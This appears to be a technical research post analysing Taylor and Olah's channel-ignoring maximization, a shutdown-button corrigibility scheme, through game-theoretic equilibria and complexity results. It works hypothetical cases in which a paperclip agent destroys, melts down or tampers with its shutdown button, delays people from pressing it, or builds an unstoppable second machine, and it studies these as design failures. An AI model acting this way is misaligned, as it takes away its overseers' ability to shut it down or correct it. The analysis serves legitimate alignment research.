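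The bound is more useful when nobody can list all the harmful actions, because someone who has the whole table and knows which action destroys the button could just delete that action. Suppose that tampering with the button always scores at least $c$ lower than doing the same work without tampering, whatever the state of the button. Then every form of tampering has a margin of at least $c$, including forms that nobody has thought of, and their total probability is at most $r/c$. Putting the button somewhere hard to reach could help make this assumption true, but it is still a strong assumption, since a clever agent might find a way to tamper without lowering its score.

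### When the test fails

The margin is positive exactly when the harmful action is not a best response to any distribution of the channel. Wang and colleagues cite this equivalence as a standard result of game theory. If the action is a best response to even one distribution, the program returns zero and the bound is vacuous.

Sometimes this is because the exact solution is itself unsafe. Add a fifth action to the game, in which the agent builds a second machine that nobody can stop and then shuts itself down. Suppose this action earns 6 whether or not anyone presses the button, and that the humans don't press it when the agent takes this action. When $p = 1/2$, shutting down and making 10 paperclips each earn 5, so building the machine is better than either. The only exact solution is now to build the machine 60 percent of the time and make 10 paperclips 40 percent of the time. This gives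 $p = 0.4$, at which both actions earn 6. The agent still gains nothing by influencing the button, but the machine is worth building whether or not the button is pressed, and the utility function doesn't count the danger.

The test can also fail when the solution is safe. Suppose the fifth action is instead a form of tampering that leaves the button unpressed and earns 11 if it is pressed and −2 if it is not. This tampering is the best response when $p$ is above two thirds, so its margin is zero. But the only exact solution is still to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips half the time. At $p = 1/2$, tampering earns half a paperclip less than the best response.

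Here designers can use the channel distribution that their policy produces. A policy's regret $r$ is the average amount by which the actions it uses fall short of the best response. If a harmful action falls short by $s$ under that distribution, its probability is at most $r/s$. This bound applies to one particular policy and depends on $P$, so it is less robust than the margin.

Another remedy is to eliminate actions in rounds. Suppose the channel is whether the security cameras are on, and stealing is worthwhile only when they are off. Stealing is then a best response to "cameras off", so it has no margin. But if the only action that turns the cameras off has a positive margin, an agent with small enough regret will rarely take it, and stealing will rarely be worthwhile. Once we eliminate that action, stealing has a positive margin too.

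Wang and colleagues prove a bound for this process. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an equilibrium with error $\varepsilon$ gives the eliminated actions a total probability of at most

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{\Delta},$$

where $L$ is the number of rounds and $\Delta$ is the margin required in each. The catch is that $\varepsilon$ must be below $\Delta^2/(24N^2A)$, where $N$ is the number of players and $A$ is the number of actions each has. For two players with four actions and a margin of 5 percent, that means a regret below about 0.00065 percent. The condition covers the worst case and may be stricter than necessary, but long chains of reasoning about what the agent won't do clearly need a more precise agent.

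### Three kinds of approximation

So far, an approximate solution has meant a policy with low regret. A well-supported solution meets a stricter requirement, that every action the agent uses, however rarely, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response. One can also require the policy to be close to an exact solution, giving each action nearly the same probability. The agent that destroys the button half the time has a regret of 2.5 percent. Its policy is well-supported only if $\varepsilon$ is at least 5 percent, because destroying the button falls short of the best response by half a paperclip. The policy is not close to the exact solution, which never destroys the button.

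Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, distinguish being almost at an equilibrium (low regret) from being near one (closeness). They construct four-player games in which low regret does not imply closeness. The payoffs of the first three players work like a circuit that starts with one half and squares it repeatedly. In the only equilibrium, the first player uses one strategy with a probability proportional to the final result, and another with twice that probability. The fourth player wins by matching the first player's strategy, so it should always pick the likelier of the two. Always picking the other is as far from the equilibrium as possible, but after ten squarings it lowers the fourth player's expected payoff by less than $10^{-308}$.

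The problem is less severe in games with two players. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that in such games, a policy is close to an exact equilibrium once its regret is exponentially small in the size of the game's description. Their argument still works if both players must use the same strategy, so it applies to channel-ignoring maximization. But exponentially small regret is a demanding requirement. If destroying the button loses the agent $c$ paperclips, an agent that destroys it half the time has a regret of $c/4$. Adding a few digits to the game's description can make $c$, and so the regret, much smaller, while the agent stays equally far from the exact solution.

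A policy can be safe without being close to an exact solution. If it is well-supported with an error below the dominance margin, it never uses the harmful action, because that action is always worse than the best one by at least the margin. In the four-action game, any error below 5 percent is enough. Low regret is a weaker guarantee because it only makes the harmful action rare.

A policy with low enough regret can be converted into a well-supported one. Chen, Deng and Teng showed in *Computing Nash Equilibria* that a regret of $\varepsilon^2/(8n)$, where $n$ is the number of actions, is enough for an error of $\varepsilon$ in polynomial time. Rubinstein uses a version in which the loss from the conversion does not depend on $n$. Both methods delete the worst actions and rescale the probabilities of the others.

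To see how much this loses for a single agent, let payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the regret is $r$, actions that fall short by more than $t$ have a total probability of at most $r/t$, since otherwise they alone would produce more regret than that. Deleting them changes the distribution of the channel, because they no longer contribute to it. The difference in score between any two actions can therefore change by up to $2r/t$. Each remaining action is then within

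$$t + \frac{2r}{t}$$

of the best response. This is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2r}$, where it equals $\sqrt{8r}$.

A regret of 1 percent thus becomes an error of about 28 percent. An error below 5 percent rules out destroying the button, but this requires a regret below about 0.03 percent.

More aggressive trimming can increase regret. The agent that makes 10 paperclips half the time and destroys the button the other half has a regret of 2.5 percent. If its designers delete the second action, the agent always makes 10 paperclips, the humans always press the button, and the regret rises to 100 percent, because destroying the button was keeping $p$ at one half. Designers who remove a harmful action therefore have to solve the problem again without it.

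Searching directly for a well-supported solution doesn't help much in the worst case. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) lowered the error that a fast algorithm can guarantee for two players from about 65 percent to 50 percent, which is still ten times too large to rule out destroying the button.

### Protecting the button

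Besides restraint, designers want an agent to keep its own shutdown mechanism working, but an agent with utility indifference won't sacrifice anything to do so. Soares and colleagues traced this to the correction term, which compensates the agent for whatever it would lose in a shutdown.

Only part of this criticism applies to Taylor and Olah's rule, which has no correction term. Suppose the agent can give up 0.1 paperclips to build machinery that stops on command, and that this machinery is worth 2 if the button is pressed. The agent builds it if $2p > 0.1(1-p)$, that is, when $p$ is above about 5 percent. So the agent has some reason to make its machinery stop on command, but not much if people rarely press the button.

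Repairing the button, by contrast, helps only through the channel. An action that repairs a broken button and makes $10-c$ paperclips earns $10-c$ if the button is unpressed and nothing if it is pressed, just like an act of sabotage that gives up $c$ paperclips. Its margin is also $c/2$, so the bound that limits sabotage limits repairs just as strictly, and an agent with zero regret does neither.

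If designers subtract $k$ from the agent's utility whenever it destroys the button, the utility it loses by doing so rises from 0.5 to $0.5 + k$. But the penalty also widens the payoff range from 10 to $10 + k$. If training can only reduce regret to a fixed share of that range, a wider range means more regret, measured in paperclips.

| Penalty | Margin | Regret of 1% of the range | Most often the agent can destroy the button |
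|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 | 7.3% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.195 | 2.0% |
| 90 | 90.5 | 1 | 1.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from a moderate penalty. Raising the penalty from 9.5 to 90 lowers the limit on sabotage by less than one percentage point, but lets the agent be about five times as careless about everything else. No penalty brings the limit below 1 percent unless the regret also falls.

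Soares and colleagues also argue that an agent that wants to deceive its programmers will respond to a penalty by looking for forms of deception the penalty doesn't cover. They think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot. This is a good argument against penalizing an ordinary maximizer, but it is weaker here because an agent that ignores the channel gains nothing by influencing the button, even without a penalty. The penalty doesn't change the margin for any form of sabotage it misses, however, so if that margin was already tiny, the problem remains.

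Penalizing sabotage still gives the agent no reason to repair the button. To give it one, designers would have to penalize the agent whenever the button is broken, no matter who broke it. The agent will then spend resources on maintenance, and how much it spends will depend on the size of the penalty. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs would waste resources repeatedly checking that behaviour.

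With a finite penalty, the waste can be modest. Suppose the button has a 1 percent chance of failing, and each check uses up 0.01 paperclips and makes failure a hundred times less likely. If the penalty is 10 paperclips, the first check reduces the expected penalty by about 0.1 and the second by only about 0.001, so the agent checks once. It would check twice if the penalty were 1,000, three times if it were 100,000, and forever only if it were infinite.

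## Which solution the agent ends up with

The four-action game in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* has only one solution. Other games have several, and some of these may be much less safe than others. Taylor and Olah give no rule for choosing among them.

### Three solutions to one game

To illustrate this, suppose the agent can melt the button down for its metal, which is enough for two extra paperclips. Destroying the button now earns 12 if the button is unpressed. If it is pressed, destroying it earns −4, perhaps because the furnace ruins equipment that people wanted to save. The pseudo-utility of destroying the button is then

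$$12(1-p) - 4p = 12 - 16p.$$

Everything else stays the same, so shutting down scores $10p$ and making 10 paperclips scores $10(1-p)$. Destroying the button is the best response when $p$ is below 1/3, making 10 paperclips is best between 1/3 and 1/2, and shutting down is best above 1/2. This gives three solutions.

| Policy | $p$ | Pseudo-utility | Real utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 make 10, 1/2 shut down | 1/2 | 5 | 0 |
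| 1/3 make 10, 2/3 destroy | 1/3 | 6.67 | 8 |
| Always destroy | 0 | 12 | 12 |

At $p = 1/2$, destroying the button scores only 4, so the old mixture is still a solution. A second solution is at $p = 1/3$, where making 10 paperclips and destroying the button both score 6.67 and shutting down scores 3.33. A third is at $p = 0$, where destroying the button scores 12 and nothing else scores more than 10. No other value of $p$ works. Between 1/3 and 1/2 the agent would always make 10 paperclips, which makes $p = 1$, and above 1/2 it would always shut down, which makes $p = 0$.

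In the original game, an agent that repeatedly switches to the best response alternates forever between making 10 paperclips and shutting down. Here it settles on destroying the button. If it starts by making 10 paperclips, the humans press the button, so it switches to shutting down. The button then stays unpressed, so it switches to destroying the button. That also leaves the button unpressed, so destroying it remains the best response.

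This agent has no incentive to influence the button. It would melt the button down for its metal even if the button were connected to nothing. The rule's guarantee therefore holds exactly, but the humans still lose their shutdown button. Farquhar and colleagues' warning about side effects applies here.

### Asking for a safe solution

Designers could ask directly whether any solution never uses a given unsafe action. The melting game has such a solution, the old mixture, but the earlier game, where the agent could build a second, unstoppable machine, has none.

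In general, this question is NP-complete. *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (Gilboa and Zemel, 1989) proved this for two-player games in which each player has a list of permitted strategies. *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2008) proved it for symmetric games with a single forbidden action. Every equilibrium in Conitzer and Sandholm's construction is symmetric, so their result applies directly to channel-ignoring maximization.

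They start from a logical formula with $n$ true/false variables and a list of conditions, each of which offers several ways to satisfy it. The game has a "setting" action for each value of each variable (such as "$x_1$ is true"), a "check" action for each variable and each condition, and one fallback action. The payoffs work as follows:

- A setting earns $n-1$ if the channel responds to a compatible setting and $n-4$ if it responds to the opposite one.
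- The check for a variable earns 0 if the channel responds to a setting of that variable and $n$ if it responds to a setting of another. If the agent uses some variable's settings with a total probability below $1/n$, this check beats $n-1$.
- The check for a condition earns 0 if the channel responds to a setting that satisfies the condition and $n$ if it responds to one that doesn't. If the agent uses no setting that satisfies the condition, this check also beats $n-1$.
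- The fallback earns $n-1$ if the channel responds to anything else and a small amount $\varepsilon$ if it responds to the fallback. Every other action earns 0 if the channel responds to the fallback.

Always choosing the fallback is a solution, because every other action then earns nothing. A solution without the fallback must give each variable a probability of exactly $1/n$, avoid contradictions and satisfy every condition. Such solutions therefore correspond exactly to the assignments that make the formula true. If the fallback destroys the button, a safe solution exists only if there is such an assignment.

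Finding some solution of this game is trivial, but finding a safe one is hard, assuming only that P ≠ NP. This hardness doesn't depend on whether PPAD is hard. Megiddo and Papadimitriou's argument against NP-hardness doesn't apply here, because a safe equilibrium may not exist.

Conitzer and Sandholm's construction also shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has more than one equilibrium, or whether any equilibrium uses a given action. So designers can't, in general, quickly rule out the existence of an unsafe solution. Counting the equilibria is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a Boolean formula.

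Gilboa and Zemel found that most of these questions become easy for correlated equilibria, in which a shared random device privately recommends an action to each player. A computer can answer them by linear programming. But the device may recommend different actions to the two players, and a single agent can't follow both.

A practical approach is to delete the unsafe action from the table, solve the smaller game, and check whether the deleted action would have been a better response. This works in the melting game. Without the destroy action, the only solution is the old mixture. At $p = 1/2$, destroying the button scores 4, less than the mixture's 5, so the mixture is also a solution of the full game. If the check fails, another solution of the smaller game might still pass, but in the worst case there are exponentially many to try.

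The check matters only if the agent can still take the unsafe action after training. If designers can actually remove that action, any solution of the smaller game is acceptable.

### Approximate versions

If a small fixed regret is allowed, the question is no longer NP-complete unless every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The mixtures in Lipton, Markakis and Mehta's proof never use an action that the exact solution avoids. So if an exact safe solution exists, trying all the simple mixtures of permitted actions will find an approximate one in quasi-polynomial time.

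Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani (2016), in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, argued that nothing much faster is possible. They showed that, for any fixed regret below one eighth of the payoff range, deciding whether a two-player game has an approximate equilibrium that avoids given actions takes time

$$n^{\tilde\Omega(\log n)}.$$

Researchers proved the same bound for several other questions, such as whether a game has two approximate equilibria that are far apart. But all these results assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI refuted in October 2026.

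The theorem therefore proves nothing as it stands, but the lower bound may still be true, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity. The proof also works under the weaker assumption that 3-SAT takes time $2^{m/(\log m)^c}$ for some constant $c$, because it turns a 3-SAT formula of length $m$ into a game with roughly $2^{\sqrt m}$ actions, and the tilde already ignores powers of $\log m$. OpenAI's algorithm saves less than one factor of $\log m$ in the exponent, so it doesn't contradict that assumption.

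The refutation also removed the support for other results in the area. Deligkas and colleagues built their games from "free games", in which a referee asks two cooperating players independent random questions. In September, a month before the refutation, Golowich (2026) used the hypothesis in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* to prove a sharper lower bound for free games. Golowich's bound for finding any approximate equilibrium at all rests on separate assumptions about PPAD.

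Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč (2011), in *Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium*, gave evidence of hardness that relies on the hidden clique problem instead of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In this problem, each pair of points in a network of $n$ points is connected with probability 1/2, and then all the points within a secret group of size $C \log n$ are connected to each other. The task is to find the group. The best polynomial-time method they knew of works only if the group has about $\sqrt n$ points. They showed that it is at least as hard to find an approximate equilibrium with nearly the highest value (the average of the two players' payoffs), to find two approximate equilibria that differ substantially, or to find one that uses few actions.

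They did not consider unsafe actions, but their construction can be adapted to include them. The game is symmetric and has one action for each point, plus a much larger set of outside actions. A point action earns $\alpha$ if the channel responds to the same point or one connected to it, and 0 otherwise. An outside action earns 1 against a randomly chosen fraction $\beta$ of the points and 0 against the rest. If the channel responds to an outside action, every outside action earns the same positive amount and every point action earns 0.

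Now suppose the outside actions are the unsafe ones. Each of them alone is an exact solution, so finding an unsafe solution is trivial. Mixing evenly over the hidden group is a safe solution with a pseudo-utility of $\alpha$, if $\beta$ is a little smaller than $\alpha$ and the group is large enough.

Any other safe policy with low regret also reveals the group. It must earn nearly $\beta$, because a randomly chosen outside action would earn that much against it. The points it uses must therefore be connected far more often than chance. It also can't concentrate on a few points, because some outside action earns 1 against all of them. One can use Austrin and colleagues' argument to recover the hidden group from such a policy. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.18$, this works for a regret of 1 percent. So even at a realistic precision, a fast general method for finding safe approximate solutions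 would solve the hidden clique problem.

### Choosing by the starting point

Designers might not need a method that works for every game. They could start training from a policy that leads to a good solution.

In the melting game, the most cautious starting policy is the worst. An agent that always shuts down leaves the button unpressed. Its best response is then to destroy the button, so it moves towards doing that, whether it changes its policy gradually or all at once.

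An agent that starts from "make 10 paperclips" can end up at a safe or an unsafe solution, depending on its step size. If it moves 10 percent of the way towards the current best response at each step, the probability $p$ of a press falls from 1 to about 1/2 and then hovers there, and the agent never destroys the button. If it moves 45 percent of the way, $p$ falls from 1 to 0.55 and then to about 0.30. This is below 1/3, so destroying the button becomes the best response, and the agent ends up always destroying it.

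Another option, which game theorists call a homotopy method, is to start with an easier game and change it slowly, adjusting the policy so that it remains a solution. Suppose the payoffs for destroying the button change steadily from the original 9 and 0 to the new 12 and −4. At $p = 1/2$, the score for destroying the button falls from 4.5 to 4, so it stays below 5. The old mixture remains a solution throughout, and an agent that tracks it arrives at the safe solution.

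Economists developed several methods of this kind to identify the most plausible equilibrium when there is more than one. But *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proved that computing the equilibrium these methods select is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is probably larger.

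The End-of-the-Line problem shows why finding the equilibrium an agent ends up with is so much harder than finding any equilibrium. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) explains that finding the end reached by following the line from the given start is PSPACE-complete. A shortcut to a different end would be enough for an ordinary equilibrium search, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

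In small games, designers can still select a solution by choosing a starting point, because they can run the procedure and inspect the result. If the agent ends up destroying the button, they can try another starting point. But they can't expect a general method for quickly predicting which starting points are safe.

### Choosing by ties or by score

A tie-breaking rule is less demanding but helps only when there are ties. In the version of the game where the agent loses nothing by destroying the button, even the smallest penalty for tampering removes the unsafe solutions and leaves only the old mixture. In the melting game, destroying the button yields two more paperclips than the next-best option at $p = 0$, so the penalty has to be larger than two paperclips. A penalty that large changes the agent's goal rather than just breaking a tie, and to set it the designers need to know how much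 the agent would gain by destroying the button.

Armstrong suggested that an agent with several solutions might as well take the one with the highest pseudo-utility. This rule gives the sensible answer in the stag hunt, but in the melting game it selects the solution of always destroying the button, which has a pseudo-utility of 12, compared with 5 for the safe mixture.

This problem comes from the selection rule, not just from the particular numbers. When $p$ is fixed at 1/2, the mixture scores 5 and destroying the button scores 4. Destroying it scores 12 only when the button is never pressed, and the agent's own policy causes that. Comparing solutions also means comparing channel distributions, so choosing by score rewards the agent for producing a convenient distribution. Taylor and Olah's definition removes that reward when the agent compares actions, but Armstrong's suggestion brings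 it back when the agent compares solutions.

The highest score is also hard to find. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate a player's highest equilibrium payoff to within any positive ratio. In their game, this payoff is $n-1$ if the formula is satisfiable and $\varepsilon$ if it isn't, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes.

Designers would do better to select a solution by a separate measure of safety, such as how often the agent destroys the button. The NP-completeness results apply to this selection in the worst case, but in a small game designers can list all the solutions and pick one.

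### When there is nothing to choose

A selection rule can't help when the only solution is a bad one. Armstrong's game with left, right and a third action has a single solution, which gives a real utility of $-W$, while the third action gives $-1$.

A fixed reference policy doesn't help either. Suppose the reference goes left with probability $l$, goes right with probability $r$, and takes the third action with probability $c$. Going left then scores $(W+1)r - Wl$, going right scores $(W+1)l - Wr$, and the third action scores $-c$. The scores for left and right add up to $l + r$, so at least one of them is zero or more. The third action could only match that if $c$ were zero, but then $l + r = 1$ and left or right scores above zero. So the agent always goes left or right, the channel responds to that choice, and the agent gets $-W$.

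A commenter objected that randomizing solves the problem: if two agents each toss a coin to choose between left and right, they get one half on average, which is better than $-1$. The arithmetic is correct for two agents. They choose opposite directions half the time and the same direction half the time, so each gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(W+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-W) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Armstrong answered that there is only one agent, and its single coin toss determines both its action and the channel's response. The directions therefore always match, and the agent gets $-W$ every time. The commenter replied that the fault then lies in the assumption of independent randomness, not in the methods. But Armstrong is right about the game as stated. All these methods evaluate the agent's action as though the channel were independent of it, so the assumption can't be separated from them.

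The commenter's calculation would describe a different kind of oversight, in which people decide whether to press the button after watching a separate test run of the same policy, with its own random choices. The channel then really is independent of what the agent does after deployment, so the agent's real utility equals its pseudo-utility. In the four-action game, the solution would earn 5 instead of 0. But half of the agents people shut down would have been about to shut down anyway, and half of those left running would have been about to make paperclips.

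## Structures that make a solution easy to find

The proof that channel-ignoring maximization is as hard as any two-player game relies on a channel with a separate value for each action. A shutdown button carries far less information, and with one, a computer can find an exact solution quickly even if the agent has thousands of actions. Other structures can also make the search easier, but most don't fit well with the channels designers worry about.

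### Channels with few values

In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the policy $d$ that sets the channel affects pseudo-utilities only through the channel distribution it produces, $q = Pd$. Each column of $P$ is the distribution that one action produces over the channel's $m$ values, and $q$ is a weighted average of these columns. The entries of each column add up to 1, so the columns lie in a space of $m-1$ dimensions. Carathéodory's theorem then implies that $q$ is a weighted average of at most $m$ of the columns.

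Any exact solution can be reduced to at most $m$ of its actions, reweighted so that they still produce $q$. Since $q$ is unchanged, so are all the pseudo-utilities. The remaining actions are therefore still best responses, so the new policy is also a solution. With a button that is either pressed or unpressed, there is always a solution that mixes at most two actions.

A computer can therefore go through every set $S$ of at most $m$ actions and check whether there are probabilities $d_a$ such that

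$$\sum_{a \in S} d_a = 1, \quad d_a \ge 0, \quad (UPd)_a \ge (UPd)_i \;\text{ for every } a \in S \text{ and every action } i.$$

Each check is a linear program. With 1,000 actions and a yes/no button, there are 1,000 single actions and 499,500 pairs to check, out of about $10^{301}$ possible sets. The number of checks grows quickly with $m$, to about 170 million for three values, 8 trillion for five and more than $10^{23}$ for ten.

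The search also makes it easier to choose among solutions. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that deciding whether some solution avoids a given unsafe action is NP-complete, but their games require a channel with as many values as there are actions. Reweighting never adds an action, so if a safe solution exists, the search will find a safe one with at most $m$ actions. In the game where the agent can melt the button down for metal, ten checks find all three solutions.

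For a button, designers don't need a list of actions, only a planner that finds the best policy for any given probability $p$ of a press. They start with the interval from 0 to 1, set $p$ to its midpoint, and run the planner. If the resulting policy leads to a press with a probability of at least $p$, they repeat this with the upper half, and otherwise with the lower half. After 20 rounds the interval is about a millionth wide, and some mixture of the policies found at its two ends has a regret of at most about two millionths of the payoff range.

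This doesn't extend to three channel values. *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (Mehta, 2014) shows that binary search finds fixed points of piecewise-linear functions in one dimension, but that the problem is already PPAD-hard in two dimensions if a circuit describes the function. With three values, the search stays easy because the actions are listed explicitly.

### Two meanings of low rank

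The small-channel method has a counterpart for ordinary games. In *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies*, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta also showed that if both players' payoff matrices have rank at most $k$, there is an equilibrium in which each player uses at most $k+1$ actions. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent. For any fixed $k$, linear programs can then find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time. A similar argument applies to the agent because its payoff matrix $N = UP$ has rank at most $m$. Their proof changes one player's strategy at a time, while a single agent has to change both roles at once, but the argument still works because the reweighted policy produces the same channel distribution.

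The main theorem in Ruta Mehta's later paper does not contradict this, because it defines the rank of a game differently, as the rank of the sum of the two payoff matrices. (Lipton's co-author is a different Mehta, Aranyak.) Under this definition, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for games of rank 3 or more, and finding a symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric game is PPAD-hard for rank 6 or more.

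For a channel-ignoring agent, that sum is $N + N^{\top}$. In the four-action game, $N$ has rank 2 and the sum has rank 4. The sum can also have lower rank than $N$. If $N_{ij} = -N_{ji}$ for all pairs of actions, the sum is zero whatever the rank of $N$. Unless PPAD is easy, Mehta's hard symmetric games must have payoff matrices whose rank grows with the number of actions, and a channel that produced them would need many values.

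### Which channels are small

A shutdown button is the best case. Taylor and Olah's opening example is close to the worst, because its channel is the source code of a program that computes the agent's reward, and even 1,000 bits of code have $2^{1000}$ possible values. Users' opinions are a similarly large channel.

Designers could group similar channel values. Lipton and colleagues proved that if a payoff matrix can be made low-rank by changing each entry by at most $\varepsilon$, the game has a simple approximate equilibrium with regret of at most $2\varepsilon$. Suppose that swapping one of the agent's channel values for another in the same group never changes the utility of an action by more than 1 percent of the payoff range. Designers can then solve the problem with one representative value for each group, and the regret in the original problem is at most 2 percent of that range.

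A coarse channel, which lumps values together, is safe only to the extent that the details it omits don't affect utility. Suppose the channel records only whether humans press the button, and the agent gets more utility the later they press it. The agent then ignores its influence on whether they press, but still gains by delaying them.

### Weak feedback

Another hope is that the problem gets easier when the agent has little influence on its channel. The closest theory concerns predictive models that change what they predict, such as a credit score that changes how people borrow. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced it in 2020 under the name performative prediction. A model $x$ produces a data distribution $\mathcal{D}(x)$, and the model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

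$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(x^*)}\,[\ell(x; z)].$$

If we replace the model with a policy, the data with the channel, and the loss with negative pseudo-utility, this becomes Taylor and Olah's condition.

The feedback strength is $\rho = L\beta/\alpha$, where $L$ measures how far the data move when the model changes, $\beta$ how fast the slope of the loss changes, and $\alpha$ how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. If two models are each retrained on the data they produced, the distance between them is multiplied by at most $\rho$. Repeated retraining therefore converges to the only stable point if $\rho$ is below 1. At $\rho = 0.9$, 22 rounds are enough to cut the distance to that point tenfold, while at $\rho = 0.99$ it may take 230.

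Suppose an app predicts a level of traffic congestion $x$ between 0 and 1, and drivers who see the prediction stay away, so the true level is $1 - \rho x$. At $\rho = 0.5$, retraining from 0 gives 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, approaching the stable value of two thirds. At $\rho = 1$, it gives 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, although a prediction of one half would be stable.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that the difficulty when $\rho$ exceeds 1 lies in the problem itself, not just in retraining. Finding a point that is stable to within $\varepsilon$ is PPAD-complete even when $\rho = 1 + O(\varepsilon)$, the loss is quadratic, and the data shift linearly with the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, their hard cases need a $\rho$ of at most 1.007.

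The core of the argument is short. Take a function $T$ whose fixed points are hard to find, and let the data respond to the model as

$$g(x) = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\, T(x)$$

for some small $\lambda$. The fixed points of $g$ are the same as those of $T$. The feedback strength is close to 1, because $g$ barely moves anything. But the distance between $x$ and $g(x)$ is only $\lambda$ times the distance between $x$ and $T(x)$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ in the new problem is an error of $\varepsilon/\lambda$ in the old one. Bringing $\rho$ closer to 1 doesn't help if the required precision rises in step.

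Just above 1 there is still a little room. The anchored method of Diakonikolas (2025), in *Pushing the Complexity Boundaries of Fixed-Point Equations*, pulls every step back towards the starting point $x_0$:

$$x_{k+1} = \lambda x_0 + (1-\lambda)\,T(x_k).$$

If $T$ stretches distances by a factor of at most $\gamma$, one step stretches them by at most $(1-\lambda)\gamma$, so the steps converge when $(1-\lambda)\gamma < 1$. At the limit, the gap between $x$ and $T(x)$ is at most $\lambda D$, where $D$ is the diameter of the set of allowed points. Setting $\lambda$ to about $\varepsilon/D$ gives a gap of about $\varepsilon$, as long as $\gamma$ is below roughly $1 + \varepsilon/D$.

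| Feedback strength | Finding an $\varepsilon$-stable point |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining converges, but slowly near 1 |
| Up to about $1 + \varepsilon^4$ | Time polynomial in the number of parameters and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Up to about $1 + \varepsilon/D$ | Number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ |
| $1 + O(\varepsilon)$, with a larger constant | PPAD-complete |

Anagnostides and colleagues also proved a lower bound that doesn't depend on assumptions about PPAD. In the hard range, an algorithm that learns about the problem only by retraining models and observing the results needs exponentially more retrainings as the number of parameters grows.

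Diakonikolas found a larger class of functions whose fixed points are easy to find. These functions may stretch distances by up to 40 percent between points that are far from being fixed, as long as the stretching fades when both points are nearly fixed. A designer would probably find it hard to check this condition before solving the problem.

### How far this applies to a channel-ignoring agent

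The theory assumes a loss that curves upward, but pseudo-utility is linear in the agent's probabilities. So $\alpha$ is zero, and $\rho$ does not fall below 1 however weakly humans respond to the agent. Suppose humans press the button 51 percent of the time if the agent makes 10 paperclips or presses it first, and 49 percent of the time otherwise. The agent has almost no influence, but repeated retraining alternates between making paperclips and shutting down because the best response changes at $p = 1/2$.

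The swings cause little regret, though. An agent that always makes paperclips gets a pseudo-utility of 4.9 where 5.1 was possible, a regret of 2 percent of the payoff range. If the two press rates were 11 and 9 percent instead, making paperclips would be best throughout, and a single round of retraining would find the exact solution. So weak influence does make channel-ignoring maximization easier, but for a simpler reason than the theory of $\rho$ provides. The less the agent's behavior changes its channel distribution, the less any mistake about that distribution matters.

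Designers can add curvature by subtracting $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\sum_a d_a'^2$ from the pseudo-utility, which penalizes concentrating on a few actions. In the four-action game, this guarantees that retraining converges once $\alpha$ is above about 17.4, but the resulting agent destroys the button about 29 percent of the time. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this sort of remedy can eliminate the meaningful equilibria if it adds enough curvature.

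Sudden jumps in the data cause a separate problem. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that they are common wherever people act on a prediction only above some threshold, and that a stable model may then not exist. Randomizing over models avoids this problem. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), an efficient algorithm can find a stable mixture of models however strong the feedback is. But stability then holds only on average over the mixture, with each model paired with the data it produced. The individual models need not be stable, so this falls short of what Taylor and Olah require of a policy.

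### Opposed and shared interests

Solutions are easy to find in zero-sum games, as the success of poker programs suggests. The game between two copies of the agent is zero-sum when $N_{ij} = -N_{ji}$, meaning that the payoff to action $i$ when $j$ sets the channel is the negative of the payoff to $j$ when $i$ sets it. Every policy then has a pseudo-utility of zero against itself, so $d$ is a solution if and only if no action has a positive payoff when $d$ sets the channel. These conditions are linear in $d$, so a linear program can find a solution.

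An overseer who opposes the agent doesn't create a game of this kind. In the example where an opponent copies the agent's 0 or 1, the agent scores when its action and the channel differ, so its two copies both score when they differ from each other and have the same interests. The copies' interests are also the same in the choice between shutting down and making 10 paperclips, where each action earns 10 if the other action sets the button and 0 if it sets the button itself.

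When interests are shared, $N$ is symmetric ($N_{ij} = N_{ji}$), and finding a solution becomes an ordinary optimization problem with objective $d^{\top}Nd$. The slope of this function in the direction of action $i$ is $2(Nd)_i$, twice the score of that action. At a stationary point, no small change in the probabilities has a positive first-order effect, so every action the agent uses has the highest score, which is the definition of a solution. With only the two actions above, and $x$ as the probability of making paperclips, the function is $20x(1-x)$. It peaks at $x = 1/2$, which is the exact solution of the four-action game.

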